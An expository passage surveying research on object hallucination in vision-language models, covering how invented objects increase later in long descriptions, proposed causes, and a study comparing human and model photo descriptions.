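Even unedited models mention things that aren't in a picture, and they do this more often towards the end of a long description. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divided 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into 4,989 separate claims and checked the objects each claim mentioned.

| Position of the claim | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
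|---|---|
| First | 4.1% |
| Second | 6.8% |
| Third | 9.7% |
| Fourth or later | 17.9% |

These figures are shares of the objects mentioned, which matters because a longer description has more chances to include an error. If every finding in a medical report had a 5% chance of being invented, a report with 5 findings would contain at least one invention 23% of the time, and one with 20 findings 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), even though the later findings would be no less reliable. This complicates results such as those in *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray reports in which 97% of the longest fifth of responses contained an invention, compared with 35% of the second-shortest fifth. (The shortest fifth had 59%, because one model gave short but poor answers.) The number of objects mentioned can't explain the LLaVA figures, because the error rate for each object also rises.

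Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that models invent objects because they run out of things they can recognise but continue as if the description should be complete, so length itself may not be the cause. They tested this with three older models, including LLaVA-1.5. Invented objects came earlier when they cropped pictures to about the central third, and when the prompt already contained two sentences about the picture and asked for other details. Both changes leave the model with less to report. The models' attention was concentrated on the matching part of the picture when they named a real object, but spread out when they named an invented one.

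The models also tended to repeat their inventions. Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each picture, and about 70% of the mentions of invented objects involved an object that appeared in more than one of the five answers. If a model repeatedly adds a chair when describing the same photograph of a table, it is probably adding the chair by default in response to that picture. So agreement between repeated descriptions isn't good evidence that a detail is in the photograph.

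An invented object can also lead to others, because the model continues from text that now mentions it. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a caption made them less likely in later sentences. Training can also reduce the problem. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a trained version of another LLaVA model invented objects at a lower rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%.

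*Tone Matters* (2026) asked three models, in increasingly forceful terms, for details such as the name on a badge or the time on a clock. The models didn't invent steadily more details as the prompts became more forceful. They invented fewer at the most forceful levels, perhaps because very insistent prompts led some models to refuse.

### People and models describing the same photographs

A longer description doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more detail. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 40 photographs from 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models, using 15 tasks that ranged from naming objects to saying where one could sit. Models wrote an average of 56.3 words per description, while people wrote 14.4. At the same length, models used less varied wording than people, and their extra words added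 less new content. The study paid people 25 cents per description, so they had little reason to write more.

Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how close a model's description was to people's descriptions of the same photograph:

$$\mathrm{HCD} = \frac{d - L}{U - L}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's description and people's descriptions, $L$ is the typical distance between people's descriptions of the same photograph, and $U$ is the approximate distance between descriptions of different photographs. A score of 0 means that the model's description is as close to people's as another person's would be, and a score of 1 means that it is about as far from theirs as a description of a different photograph.

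The models scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, such as naming the type of scene or its main objects. The photographs had never been published, and the prompts didn't reveal what was in them, so such a low score would be very hard to achieve without using the images. This is good evidence that models' ordinary descriptions depend on the picture.

The models did worse when they had to say what a person could do in the scene, such as how to walk through it or where to sit. Scores on these tasks were about 0.18 higher than the average of the others. Changing the prompt or giving the models explicit information about the layout didn't close the gap, and newer models showed no clear improvement. The score compares the models' answers with people's answers and doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could score badly for suggesting a good seat that few people would mention. But the weakness is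 consistent with the near-chance results on depth and matching points, since someone choosing where to sit needs to know how far away things are and what is in the way.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that models may have had little chance to learn from captions what a person could do in a scene. The captions they examined rarely mention it, perhaps because people seldom write down what would be obvious to anyone there.
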